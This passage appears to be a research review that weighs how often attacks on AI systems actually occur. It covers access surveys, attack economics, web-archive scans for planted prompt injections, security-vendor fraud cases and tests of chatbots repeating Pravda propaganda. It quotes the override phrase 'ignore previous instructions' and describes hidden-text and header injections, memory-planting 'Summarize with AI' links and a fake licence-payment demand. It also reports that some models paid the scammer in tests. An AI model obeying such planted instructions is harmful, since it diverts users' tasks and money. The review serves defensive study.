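Every attack depends on some kind of access. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked 271 people who build or run AI systems how much access their organisations gave to outsiders. The survey ran from April to July 2023 and covered the conditions for the six most studied attacks. These are poisoning, backdoors, evasion (fooling a finished model with altered inputs), model stealing (copying a model by studying its answers), and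 two privacy attacks, one that reveals whether a person's record was in the training data and one that reveals what traits the data had.

The conditions for all six attacks existed somewhere in the sample, but several were uncommon. Only 6.6% of respondents said that outsiders could access their training data directly. A backdoor attacker must also be able to send the finished model an input containing the trigger, and only 4.7% of respondents allowed both kinds of access. Evasion is easiest when an attacker can access both the model's internal parameters and its inputs, which 4.1% of respondents allowed. About 35% met the conditions for a version of evasion that doesn't require access to the model's internals.

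Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers often assume attackers have too much access. Many evasion attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. Far more allowed no queries (36.5%), fewer than 100 (about 15%) or an unlimited number (about 15%). In 13 of 16 poisoning papers covered by an earlier review, the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three it could alter even more. Few respondents drew 10% to 30% of their data from public sources. Most used either much more public data or none.

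Research on language models has largely answered this last criticism, because the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used were a tiny share of the training text. The survey also found indirect routes for attackers, which the low figures for direct access do not reflect. At least 42% of respondents who kept their training data closed had taken some of it from public sources, where an attacker could have planted material. Nearly half of all respondents fine-tuned someone else's model, which could already contain a backdoor.

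These figures measure opportunities for attack, not the number of attacks that took place. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the small share of exposed systems may help explain why so few incidents are on record. They also warn that true exposure may be higher, because respondents could describe only the routes they knew about.

Practitioners sometimes know of attacks that never become public, and an earlier survey by some of the same researchers collected reports of real poisoning and evasion. But surveys can miss attacks, because respondents can only report those that somebody noticed. Even in an anonymous survey, they may keep quiet out of loyalty or because of a confidentiality agreement. The 2023 survey asked people to rate how easily they would detect an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers centred on 50 and varied so widely that the team left the question out of its analysis.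 Guessing by most respondents would produce roughly this pattern.

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) reviews the literature and finds low awareness of security among practitioners. In one set of interviews from 2021, almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, yet 24% had never heard of any of the common attacks the interviewers mentioned. Practitioners who have never heard of poisoning are unlikely to identify it as the cause when a model behaves oddly.

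Practitioners' main concern has changed with the technology. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies, it was poisoning. By 2026 it was prompt injection, according to the ranking that Lambros and Wilson reported. The 2023 survey is little help in judging the newer concern because Grosse and colleagues excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Its questions covered access to a model and its data, whereas an agent's exposure depends on what outside text it reads and what its tools allow it to do.

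### Why most possible attacks go unused

Florêncio and Herley (2013) examined a similar puzzle in ordinary internet crime in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, first released in 2011. They asked why everyone isn't hacked every day, even though most people ignored most security advice. In one survey, 90% used the same password for several accounts. Yet estimates suggested that criminals hijacked the accounts of fewer than 5% of users in a year.

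Security experts often say that a system is only as strong as its weakest link, because a determined attacker will find it. Florêncio and Herley point out that this cannot describe two billion internet users, since there are nowhere near enough attackers to study each one. A criminal who wants money from strangers has to choose a method and try it on many people, and the method must pay on average. In slightly simplified notation, the expected profit from attacking N people is

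(1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + p_N G_N) − C(N)

where s is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud, p is each person's chance of falling for the attack, G is what the attacker would gain from that person, and C(N) is the total cost of reaching all N people. If the result is negative, the attack is a bad business, even if some victims would be very profitable.

Their example is a password based on the name of the user's dog. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding out a dog's name takes $2 of someone's time, that the name gives access to a bank account for one person in 500, and that each of those accounts holds $400. Suppose also that the bank stops half of the thefts. Trying this on a million people would cost $2 million and bring in $400,000. A criminal who happened to know the right dog's name could exploit the weakness, but using it against people in bulk would lose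 money.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, distinguishes attacks by how their costs grow with the number of targets. Sending a phishing email to twice as many people costs hardly any more, but researching twice as many people costs about twice as much. An attacker who does research therefore needs a way to pick out profitable victims in advance. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to pay off, the attacker must find a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everyone else. Signs that reliable are rare, so most profitable victims escape attack.

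AI could change these sums considerably. If an agent could look up a dog's name for five cents, the million attempts in the example would cost $50,000 and still bring in $400,000. If each attempt were a hundred times cheaper, Herley's calculation would require only one success in 2,000, and the attacker's sign would have to be only five times more common among profitable victims. People would lose much of the protection they got from being too much trouble to attack. Herley acknowledges that if an attack cost nothing, the need to make a profit would no longer limit it.

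But Herley argues that costs never fall that far, partly because getting into an account is only the first step. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with stolen passwords has to recruit money mules, people who receive the money and send it on by an irreversible method. Each mule is useful only once or twice. According to Herley, the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does. Even the network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. Mass attacks also alert defenders and attract competitors, who divide the same victims.

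Cheap automation thus weakens the argument most for attacks in which research on each victim was the main expense. It weakens it less for attacks in which the difficulty is turning access into money. Agents with payment tools could remove that difficulty too, because an agent can send an attacker cryptocurrency without a money mule, and no bank can reverse the payment. The hidden payment instructions that Zscaler found on websites in 2026 are an attempt to get agents to make such payments. They also take little effort to spread, since the same text can target every agent that visits the page.

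The economic argument covers only attackers who want money from strangers. Florêncio and Herley exclude spies, vandals, people with a grudge and anyone else who values a particular target for its own sake. A government that wants a certain official's email will pay for research that would cost a thief more than the attack could earn.

### Whether every model needs protection

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most applications have no immediate need for robust models, which are trained to withstand adversarial inputs. Such training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing, and the model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so some companies may do better without it.

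They illustrate the trade-off with a simple calculation. Suppose an ordinary model is right in a share A of normal cases, a share p of all inputs are attacks, and every attack fools it. Its error rate is then 1 − A + pA. A robust model loses some accuracy, z, but handles attacks as well as it handles normal inputs, so its error rate is 1 − A + z. The robust model is better only if z is smaller than pA. If the ordinary model has 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate. Many robust models would fall short of that, and they also cost more to train.

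The result depends heavily on treating all mistakes as equally costly. Raff and colleagues recognise that they often aren't. For example, an honest borrower who gets a loan by mistake may return the money, but a fraudster will have moved it abroad. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same calculation favours the robust model until its accuracy falls to about 86%. A company that doesn't know how often it is attacked, or what an attack would cost, can get almost any answer from the formula.

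Raff and colleagues also examined eight well-known cases, most of them from the MITRE ATLAS catalogue, and found that measures outside the model would usually have been a sufficient defence. In the most expensive case, criminals in China used stolen photographs and faked video to get past a tax office's face recognition, and obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices. Raff and colleagues recommend registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key rather than building a better face recogniser. Attacks on machine learning had thus already caused serious documented harm, again by fairly direct means.

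They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models many others build on, and expect the need for robust models to grow as other weaknesses disappear. One of the eight cases already required a robust model. Researchers had found text that made the antivirus program Cylance treat a file as harmless, and could add it to malware. Restricting access was impossible because anyone could buy the program and study it at home.

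The paper does not cover prompt injection or agents, and its reasoning only partly applies to them. Its main advice, to secure the system around the model, suits agents well and resembles David C's advice to assume that an attacker could take control of an assistant's tools. Its treatment of poisoning is less suited to language models trained on public web pages. Raff and colleagues put the chance of a poisoning attack at close to zero for a typical company and recommend signing each piece of data cryptographically, so that any later change is obvious. They accept that an attacker might still poison the data at its source, which is the main danger for these language models. A signature would only confirm that the hostile page had not changed since the developer collected it.

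### Why researchers publish so many attacks

Most possible attacks may never happen, yet researchers publish many papers about them. One explanation, which Youqian Zhang gives in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, is that attacks are easier to publish than defences. An attack paper only has to show that one system fails under some conditions. Reviewers expect a defence to withstand many attacks, including new ones designed to defeat it, without making the system much slower or less accurate. Each new model also gives researchers something new to attack.

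Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of the field and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. The imbalance was much greater at security conferences (189 attack papers to 90 on defence) than at AI conferences (332 to 297). This supports the idea that a research community's customs affect what it publishes, although researchers may also send each kind of paper where they expect it to be accepted. Single reviews have a large effect on these totals, which makes them less reliable. A review of attacks on models whose inner workings are hidden cites 172 attack papers and only 5 on defence, while one on mathematical guarantees of robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 on defence.

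Companies add to the imbalance by keeping their defences private. Zhang quotes researchers who reviewed methods for copying models out of phones and other devices and were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds of attack. Such solutions may well exist. Someone who reads only the published research will know how an attack performed against an undefended model, but not how it would perform against a commercial product's filters and monitoring.

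The strongest argument for publishing attacks early is that developers need to know about a weakness in time to protect their systems before anyone is harmed. When Carlini and colleagues studied expired domains, they knew of no real attack on a dataset gathered from the web, but they warned the maintainers, and six of the ten datasets gained a way to detect altered images. Attack research can also calm fears. Zhang cites a review showing that some attacks that reconstruct private training data were less dangerous than earlier papers had suggested.

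Zhang accepts that this justifies many attack papers in a young field but doubts that it explains the whole pattern. In the reviews Zhang studied, the gap between attack and defence papers widened from 2017 to 2022, as the main types of attack became well known. By then, defenders got little new warning from another way to fool an image classifier.

The early warning was more clearly useful for prompt injection. Researchers described the indirect form in 2023, and by 2026 security firms were finding hostile instructions on public websites. Developers had about three years to prepare, and some of the models in the contests described earlier had become much harder to attack than others. Zhang notes that turning a published defence into real protection is often an engineering problem, because the defence may slow a product down or require changes to the systems around it. A warning gives developers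 time to do that work, but they still have to judge the attack likely enough to justify the expense.

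## Scans of the live web for instructions aimed at AI systems

How much a developer should spend on defending an agent against prompt injection depends partly on how often the agent will encounter hostile instructions. Researchers can estimate this for the public web by searching an archive. Common Crawl, a non-profit, collects two to three billion pages a month and lets anyone download the copies. A search can show that somebody published an instruction, but the archive doesn't record which AI systems read the page or what they did next.

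### How many pages carry instructions

The most thorough count comes from Khodayari and colleagues, a team of academic and independent researchers rather than a security vendor. They processed about half of the October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Running a language model over that much text would have cost too much, so they searched for fixed phrases. They collected known examples, such as "ignore previous instructions", from research papers and industry reports, then swapped in other verbs and nouns to produce 3,963 phrases.

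The search returned 27,860 matches. Many were in tutorials, news articles and documentation that discussed prompt injection without attempting it. To remove these, the team grouped matches with the same wording and position, labelled the groups by hand, opened representative pages in a browser and individually reviewed any matches that were still unclear. They kept a match only if the text worked as an instruction to an AI system, rather than just describing or quoting one. This left 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. More than 70% of the hosts with a matching phrase had no confirmed injection, so counting raw matches would have greatly overstated the problem.

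The prevalence follows directly:

9,676 pages ÷ 1,200 million addresses ≈ 8 pages per million

That is about one page in 124,000. The instructions appeared on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or about 11.5 per million. The page figure better indicates how often an agent would come across an instruction. Since a site owner can add the same text to thousands of pages at once, the host figure is the better guide to how many people are planting them.

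About 81% of the confirmed injections were in material that the site's own operator had published, and another 18% were in content that outsiders supply to a platform, such as job advertisements. Only 220 injections were in comments, forum posts and similar contributions from users. They appeared on 127 pages, or about one page in nine million. An attacker who wants to reach the readers of somebody else's site would probably try comments first.

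Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. Their search phrases would miss unfamiliar wording, most other languages, encoded text and text inside images. The archive leaves out pages behind a login. It would also miss a site that shows its hidden text only to a particular AI agent and sends everyone else, including Common Crawl, a clean page. This is technically easy, and some servers already classify their visitors. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) found 139 sites whose responses recorded whether the visitor was an AI bot, and 136 of them recorded that it was.

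One of the team's rules could instead have inflated the count. Before a server sends a page, it sends headers, which are lines of technical information that browsers do not display. The researchers automatically accepted every match in a header because they reasoned that no standard header would contain a phrase like "ignore previous instructions". Headers supplied 5,408 of the 12,075 confirmed injections, so a mistake in this rule could have a large effect on the total.

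Later work by Andrews, whose employer, Signals Corps, sells security for AI agents, offers a partial check on this rule. Andrews read the headers of 217 million pages from the September 2026 archive and found 7,959 sites with headers written for AI systems. Almost all of these headers only pointed to another resource, such as a file of information for AI tools. Just 30 sites attempted an injection, 22 of them as a prank. Khodayari's team required one of their phrases as well as "AI" in the header's name, and relying on the name alone would have been a serious error. The automatic rule was probably sound, given this extra requirement and the fact that 24 of Andrews's 30 sites used a header called X-AI, which was also the most common one in the earlier study.

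### What the instructions ask for

To find a wider range of instructions, Khodayari and colleagues also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected computers directly and can find ones that no web page links to. They retrieved only results that matched their phrases, so there is no total to divide by and these extra cases can't be used to estimate prevalence. The Common Crawl cases and these extra ones total 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts.

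| Aim of the instruction | Injections | Share | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 58% | Return random numbers |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 27% | Do not train on this content |
| Expose AI visitors | 3,096 | 20% | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% | Drop the current task and do another |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | 10% | Write only positive reviews |
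| Obtain data | 13 | 0.1% | Reveal the developer's instructions |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one instruction could have several aims. The researchers class disruption as offensive and the next two aims as defensive, but the two are hard to separate. Nearly all the disruptive instructions were to produce nonsense, and they were usually aimed at scrapers, programs that copy content from websites. A website owner who feeds nonsense to a scraper may well see this as self-defence. Only 157 instructions contained destructive commands, such as deleting a database.

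The 13 attempts to obtain data are closest to the attacks that worry security researchers most. Nine were for the system's hidden instructions and four were for secrets, and together they appeared on ten pages. Even if all ten pages had come from the Common Crawl part of the collection, they would be one in 120 million of the pages there.

The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. The team grouped injections with nearly the same wording into templates, and 54 templates covered 95% of the injections. Five of the ten most common templates each appeared on no more than six hosts, though on as many as 3,368 pages. About 1,020 hosts carried instructions for AI systems to repeat a fixed piece of text indefinitely, and almost the same number used a header called X-LLM. These are probably the same hosts, which would mean that copies of a single server setup make up half of the hosts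 in the collection.

Many of the instructions were also old. Among Internet Archive copies of the affected pages from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection.

### Whether models obey them

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions, all worded differently, by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Developers give web pages to models in different formats, so the team tried four: plain text with the code removed, the page's HTML, the server's full response including headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser would display it. The researchers read the outputs of all 5,200 trials.

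The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of the plain-text trials and in 0.2% to 1.1% of trials in the formats that kept some of the page's structure. Small open models had the highest rate, 8% on plain text, while the commercial models followed the instruction in 5 of 800 trials across all formats. The researchers attribute the higher plain-text rate to the loss of the page's code, which shows where the text came from. An instruction inside a hidden element looks suspicious, but without the code it reads like any other sentence on the page.

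The low rates for HTML and full responses are partly due to long pages overwhelming some models, which gave no usable answer in 20% of the HTML trials and 26% of the full-response trials. Excluding those failures raises the two rates only to about 1.4% and 0.3%, so they do not account for most of the difference. The plain-text rate may be too low, because removing a page's code usually removes its headers and comments as well, and some of the instructions may never have reached the model. In six trials, a model pointed out the planted instruction and then followed it anyway.

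These rates are well below what skilled attackers achieve. Andrews cites 2025 tests in which attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded 11.2% of the time with its defences on. Most of the instructions on the web are crude by comparison, and 99% of them simply tell the model to abandon its task. But the trials covered only summaries, and an agent with tools could be more or less vulnerable.

Whether a model complies also depends on the user's instructions. Andrews showed test headers to three Claude models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The models normally noticed the headers and ignored them, but they complied in seven of the nine runs in which the user had asked them to follow the site's instructions.

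*Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) describes a test of whether real crawlers would obey instructions hidden in a web page. For 11 days in April 2026, a researcher's personal website included tiny white text asking AI agents to open a tracking address and give their own name. The address received 48 outside requests. Eleven of them, mostly from the crawlers of OpenAI and the Chinese search company Baidu, included the code that identified the hidden text, but none of these gave a name. The write-up treats this as partial compliance. A simpler explanation is that crawlers routinely open any address they find on a page. OpenAI's crawler left the name blank or sent the unfilled placeholder, as a program would if it had copied the address without understanding the request. The test ended after somebody reported the hidden text to the site's hosting provider.

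At 8 pages per million, an agent that read 1,000 randomly chosen pages a day as plain text would come across about three pages with planted instructions in a year. If it obeyed 3.9% of them, it would follow one roughly every nine years, and the result would most likely be a page of gibberish. However, agents do not choose pages at random, and a criminal can make a page appear near the top of the results for searches that agents are likely to run.

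### Google's scan

Google searched the same archive for common phrases, then had its Gemini model judge what each suspicious text was for and whether it belonged with the rest of the page. People reviewed what was left. Gemini could handle more varied cases than fixed rules can, but both studies began with a list of known phrases, so they would miss much of the same unfamiliar wording.

Google's categories are similar to Khodayari's. Besides pranks, Google found owners trying to promote their businesses, owners trying to keep AI systems away, and some who only wanted AI summaries to include useful context. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that sends an endless stream of text. In the malicious category, Google found a few attempts to steal data and several commands to delete the user's files, which it thought unlikely to work. It concluded that attackers were not yet making large-scale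 use of the data-stealing methods that researchers published in 2025. Khodayari's separate count, which found 13 attempts to obtain data, supports this.

Google also repeated its scan on several editions of the archive and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the number of cases, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. If Google counted pages, a single owner could have produced the increase, since one host in Khodayari's collection had 1,262 copies of the same instruction. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and sophisticated because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers are automating their work. Those are good reasons, and the criminals' tools that Underhill described in August 2026 fit the prediction, but the 32% figure adds little support.

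Google did not report any AI system obeying an instruction. It has a commercial incentive to understate the risk, because alarm could hurt its AI products, and one to overstate it, because alarm could help its security services. It left social media for a separate study because Common Crawl skips most large platforms.

Two later scans looked at llms.txt files, which websites can use to provide information for AI tools. These files are an obvious place for an attack because they are meant for AI systems to read. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* covers 584,107 of them, a few of which contained prompt injections. Signals Corps, Andrews's employer, checked the files of 113,457 sites and found injection attempts on two.

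An llms.txt file written without malicious intent can also be dangerous if it refers to something that no longer exists, or never did. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported in August 2026 that researchers had found 120 domains with references to unclaimed resources, and that agents inside corporate networks had installed code as a result. The weakness is similar to that of the expired domains Carlini's team bought, and a search for hostile phrases would not find it.

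### Attempts to take money

Security companies usually start from suspicious sites in their own monitoring data, so they find more crime than they would by searching an archive. However, they seldom say how many pages they examined.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published 12 cases in March 2026, along with one it had first reported the previous December. The December case was a fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses", with a fake discount and invented comments. Its page contained hidden instructions for any AI system that reviewed advertisements to approve the ad. Unit 42 counted 24 attempts on one page. The attacker had written the instruction in several languages, encoded it, split it between different parts of the page and added a script that assembled it only after the page had loaded. These methods are far more elaborate than the typical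 instruction in the archive. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad-checking system in actual use.

The other 12 cases vary widely. Some pages contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, make a donation or buy running shoes, and one promoted a site impersonating a betting company. Another case was a personal website with an order to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Unit 42 could rarely see which attacks worked, so it rated each case by what its author had asked for. An instruction to "delete your database" therefore counts as critical, even if no agent with database access ever read it. Requests for irrelevant output were the most common kind, at 28.6%, followed by data destruction at 14.2%. Unit 42 did not give a total for these percentages.

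Unit 42 describes the technique as "actively weaponized". Its cases show that fraudsters have tried it, which the archive searches did not establish, but they do not show an agent obeying the instructions. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that block these attacks.

Zscaler, which also sells protection, investigated whether a fraud of this kind had made any money. The site, which Zscaler described in July 2026, posed as documentation for a Python software package and used search-engine tricks to appear near the top of the results. Its operators used hidden text to tell agents that a missing licence had caused an error, which they could fix by paying $3 by card or about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. Anyone who paid in cryptocurrency received a fake key. The demand also appeared in the page's structured data, which is meant for search engines and which some agents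 may trust more than ordinary text.

In Zscaler's own test, an agent visited the site with payment tools, no spending limit and instructions to work independently. The company tried 26 models in this setup, using no real money, and four paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler also tested a fake version of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency investments, with hidden text saying it was the official site. No model treated the fake as official when it could also see the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 did so in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another. These results show only what could happen to an agent with the same tools and permissions, although Zscaler says they demonstrate "measurable real-world impact".

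Cryptocurrency payments provide unusually good evidence because anyone can look up what a wallet has received. The scammer's wallet had received money, but SC Media reported that none of the payments matched the small amount the site requested. Zscaler suggests that the larger payments may have come from earlier frauds. It is therefore unlikely that many agents had paid in cryptocurrency by then. The wallet's records do not rule out card payments, which are private, and a victim might easily overlook a $3 charge. The site also showed its demand to human visitors, so even a payment of the right size would not prove that an agent had made it.

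The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident database, lists unauthorised payments and financial losses, but Zscaler's evidence supports only an attempted fraud with no known victim.

Several companies may be describing the same small group of sites. The shop selling running shoes is on both Unit 42's list and Zscaler's, which includes it among ten sites connected to a single account on the code-sharing service GitHub. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covers a set of instructions that another security company, Forcepoint, found in April 2026. One of these combined a PayPal link with a payment of exactly $5,000, as did one of Unit 42's. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* explains that Forcepoint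 had searched for familiar phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions", so some overlap would be unsurprising. This possible overlap makes the three companies' reports weaker evidence that the crime is spreading.

### Links that plant a memory

In February 2026, Microsoft found ordinary businesses using a quite different method, based on buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Many AI assistants accept links that open a new conversation with a message already written, and the buttons use such links. The message asks the assistant to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants can also save facts about a user and apply them in later conversations, so if the assistant saves that instruction, its advice may favour the company weeks later.

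With this method, the attacker's words arrive as the user's own message, so teaching a model to distrust web pages, which can hinder hidden text on a page, would not help.

Over 60 days, Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One of the companies was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools whose makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". A marketing department can add such a button to its website by installing a plugin, which probably explains why so many unrelated companies used nearly the same wording.

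Microsoft says the scale and variety of the cases suggest that the technique is already widespread. The number of companies is good evidence that it has spread beyond a few experimenters. However, 50 is the number of different prompts, and we don't know how many people received each one. Microsoft doesn't report how many emails it examined or how many people clicked.

Microsoft's article also does not report a customer whose assistant gave biased advice as a result. It uses an invented website to show how a planted memory would look in an assistant's settings, and it says that success varied between assistants and over time. Some behaviours previously reported in Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, no longer worked. The article includes instructions for finding these links with Defender, a security product that Microsoft sells.

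The study covers links in emails and on websites. It does not estimate how many emails contain hidden instructions for an assistant that reads the inbox, though an attacker would use such an email to reach the invoice agent described at the beginning. Only companies that can scan private messages can count such emails.

### Rising detections in customers' prompts

Some security products check the text that a customer's AI systems receive, including text from private documents and tools. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) uses such data from Check Point, another company that sells protection. Detections of long malicious texts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of everything observed in May, while detections of short ones hardly changed.

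Check Point interprets the rise as a sign of indirect injection, because an attacker's instruction usually reaches an agent inside a long document or web page, while users who type hostile requests tend to keep them short. In its summary of the report, Check Point Research says only that the pattern "suggests" indirect injection is becoming more relevant in practice. This caution is justified, because length is an indirect measure and other changes could have caused the rise. For instance, employees may have been testing their companies' new agents, or Check Point may have gained customers who use AI differently.

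False alarms are another possible cause. A hypothetical detector that wrongly flags one passage in 10,000 would flag a one-passage prompt 0.01% of the time, but a 100-passage document about 1% of the time. Check Point's detector may be much better than this. But Check Point reports that prompts grew as companies adopted agents and began feeding them web pages and documents, so a similar effect could have contributed to the rise. This possibility is worth taking seriously because most of the matches in Google's early searches were harmless texts about prompt injection.

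A rate near 1% is more than 1,000 times Khodayari's 8 pages per million, but it is a share of the texts that a detector scanned as they passed through customers' AI systems. Khodayari's figure is the share of archived web pages on which researchers confirmed an instruction. To make the two comparable, Check Point would have to manually review a random sample of its long detections and publish how many contained an instruction that an outsider had planted.

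## Tests of public chatbots for planted content

Public chatbots allow a more direct test of planted content than an archive of web pages does. Anyone can ask a chatbot about a published false claim and see whether the answer repeats it. Journalists, academics and a company that rates news sites have tried this since 2025, mostly with Russian propaganda.

A wrong answer alone does not show whether the claim came from the model's training or from a web search, and people have often conflated the two in public debate.

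### NewsGuard's audit of the Pravda network

Pravda is a network of websites that pose as news outlets and republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, with no original articles. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, it started in April 2022 and had about 150 sites covering 49 countries by March 2025. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, counted more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 and warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers.

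NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested whether a Moscow-based network had succeeded in getting chatbots to repeat its false claims. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. The audit used 15 false narratives (Shumlianskyi, 2025, *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda*).

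*Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) describes NewsGuard's usual method, which is to ask a chatbot about each claim in three ways. An "innocent" prompt asks about the claim neutrally, a "leading" prompt assumes it is true and asks for more detail, and a "malign" prompt imitates a propagandist who wants the chatbot to write up the falsehood. Putting three versions of fifteen narratives to ten chatbots produces 450 answers, the total that the online journal Ridl gives.

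According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in the rest. Ridl reports that 56 answers, or 12%, linked to a Pravda site.

About 150 answers repeated a false claim. Even if all 56 links were in these answers, more than 60% of the 150 cited no Pravda page. The true share is higher, because some of the links were in answers that debunked the claim. Since Pravda copies its articles from elsewhere, the chatbots could have picked up the same claims from the original sources. The 33% therefore measures how often chatbots repeated claims that Pravda had spread, whether or not Pravda was the reason.

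### A reply with different prompts

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues published a peer-reviewed reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in October 2025. They criticised NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and for not publishing its full set of prompts or its scoring rules. They also accused it of lumping together claims that chatbots had repeated and claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard counted debunkings separately in its breakdown, so the last charge is harder to accept for the 33% figure, although outsiders can't check how it scored each answer.

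The team ran its own test on 22 April 2025, using ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Testers in Manchester and Bern each put 13 English prompts to every chatbot four times, producing 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard's report. Another five closely followed very specific Pravda stories that nobody had debunked, such as ones about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The other three concerned broad claims that major news outlets had debunked many times. The citations were very unevenly distributed.

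| Type of prompt | Answers | Answers citing Pravda | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five prompts from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 | 9% |
| Five specific claims from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 | 13% |
| Three broad claims, widely debunked | 96 | 0 | 0% |

The overall figure of 8% depends on how many prompts of each type the team included. It would have been zero with only broad claims and 13% with only specific ones. On NewsGuard's own prompts, the team found a rate of 9%, not far from NewsGuard's 12%, so the two studies roughly agree about how often chatbots cite Pravda.

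The NewsGuard audit and the study by Alyukov and colleagues differ much more on how often chatbots repeat the claims, and the type of prompt can't explain all of that difference. Even if all 21 false answers in the academic study had come from the five prompts it borrowed from NewsGuard, the rate for those prompts would have been only 13%. NewsGuard's full set may have been harder than those five. NewsGuard also tested six chatbots that the academic study left out. In a broader NewsGuard test later in 2025, two of those six repeated false claims most often, Inflection's Pi 57% of the time and Perplexity 47%, according to the Ukrainian technology site Mezha.

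The academic study's 416 answers came from only 13 questions, and most of the repeats added little because three of the four chatbots nearly always gave the same result when given the same prompt again. Copilot supplied almost all the Pravda citations, while Gemini, which rarely or never cited the network, gave 14 of the 21 false answers. A chatbot can evidently repeat a Pravda claim without citing Pravda, or do the reverse. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links, only four used them to support the falsehood, though about ten others presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

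### Gaps in reliable information

Alyukov and colleagues tested the theory of LLM grooming, which holds that propagandists flood the web so that language models will absorb their claims. They argue that if grooming had worked, chatbots would have cited Pravda in response to every type of prompt. Instead, chatbots cited Pravda when they searched for something that reliable outlets had not covered. Researchers call such a gap a data void, and on this view the chatbot uses a bad source because it can't find a better one.

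Sadeghi (2025), an editor at NewsGuard, gives the company's side in *AI and Data Voids*. Sadeghi accepts that chatbots do well on heavily reported events. For instance, when NewsGuard asked about the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, every chatbot except China's DeepSeek correctly described it as a Russian atrocity. But Sadeghi argues that propagandists create and fill data voids on purpose. In January 2025, Russian state media invented a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen and claimed that a missile strike in Ukraine had killed him. Almost nothing else online mentioned anyone of that name, and several chatbots repeated the story as fact.

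Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda translates pro-Kremlin articles in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, while somebody aiming at data voids would choose obscure subjects. This is a reasonable point about Pravda's intentions, but it does little to reassure users, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids without aiming at them. Successful retrieval poisoning would also produce the observed pattern. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, hostile text was harder to get into the top search results when many genuine documents answered the question.

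There is little evidence about intentions on either side. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since four days after publishing the audit it announced a service that helps AI companies block foreign propaganda (NewsGuard, 2025).

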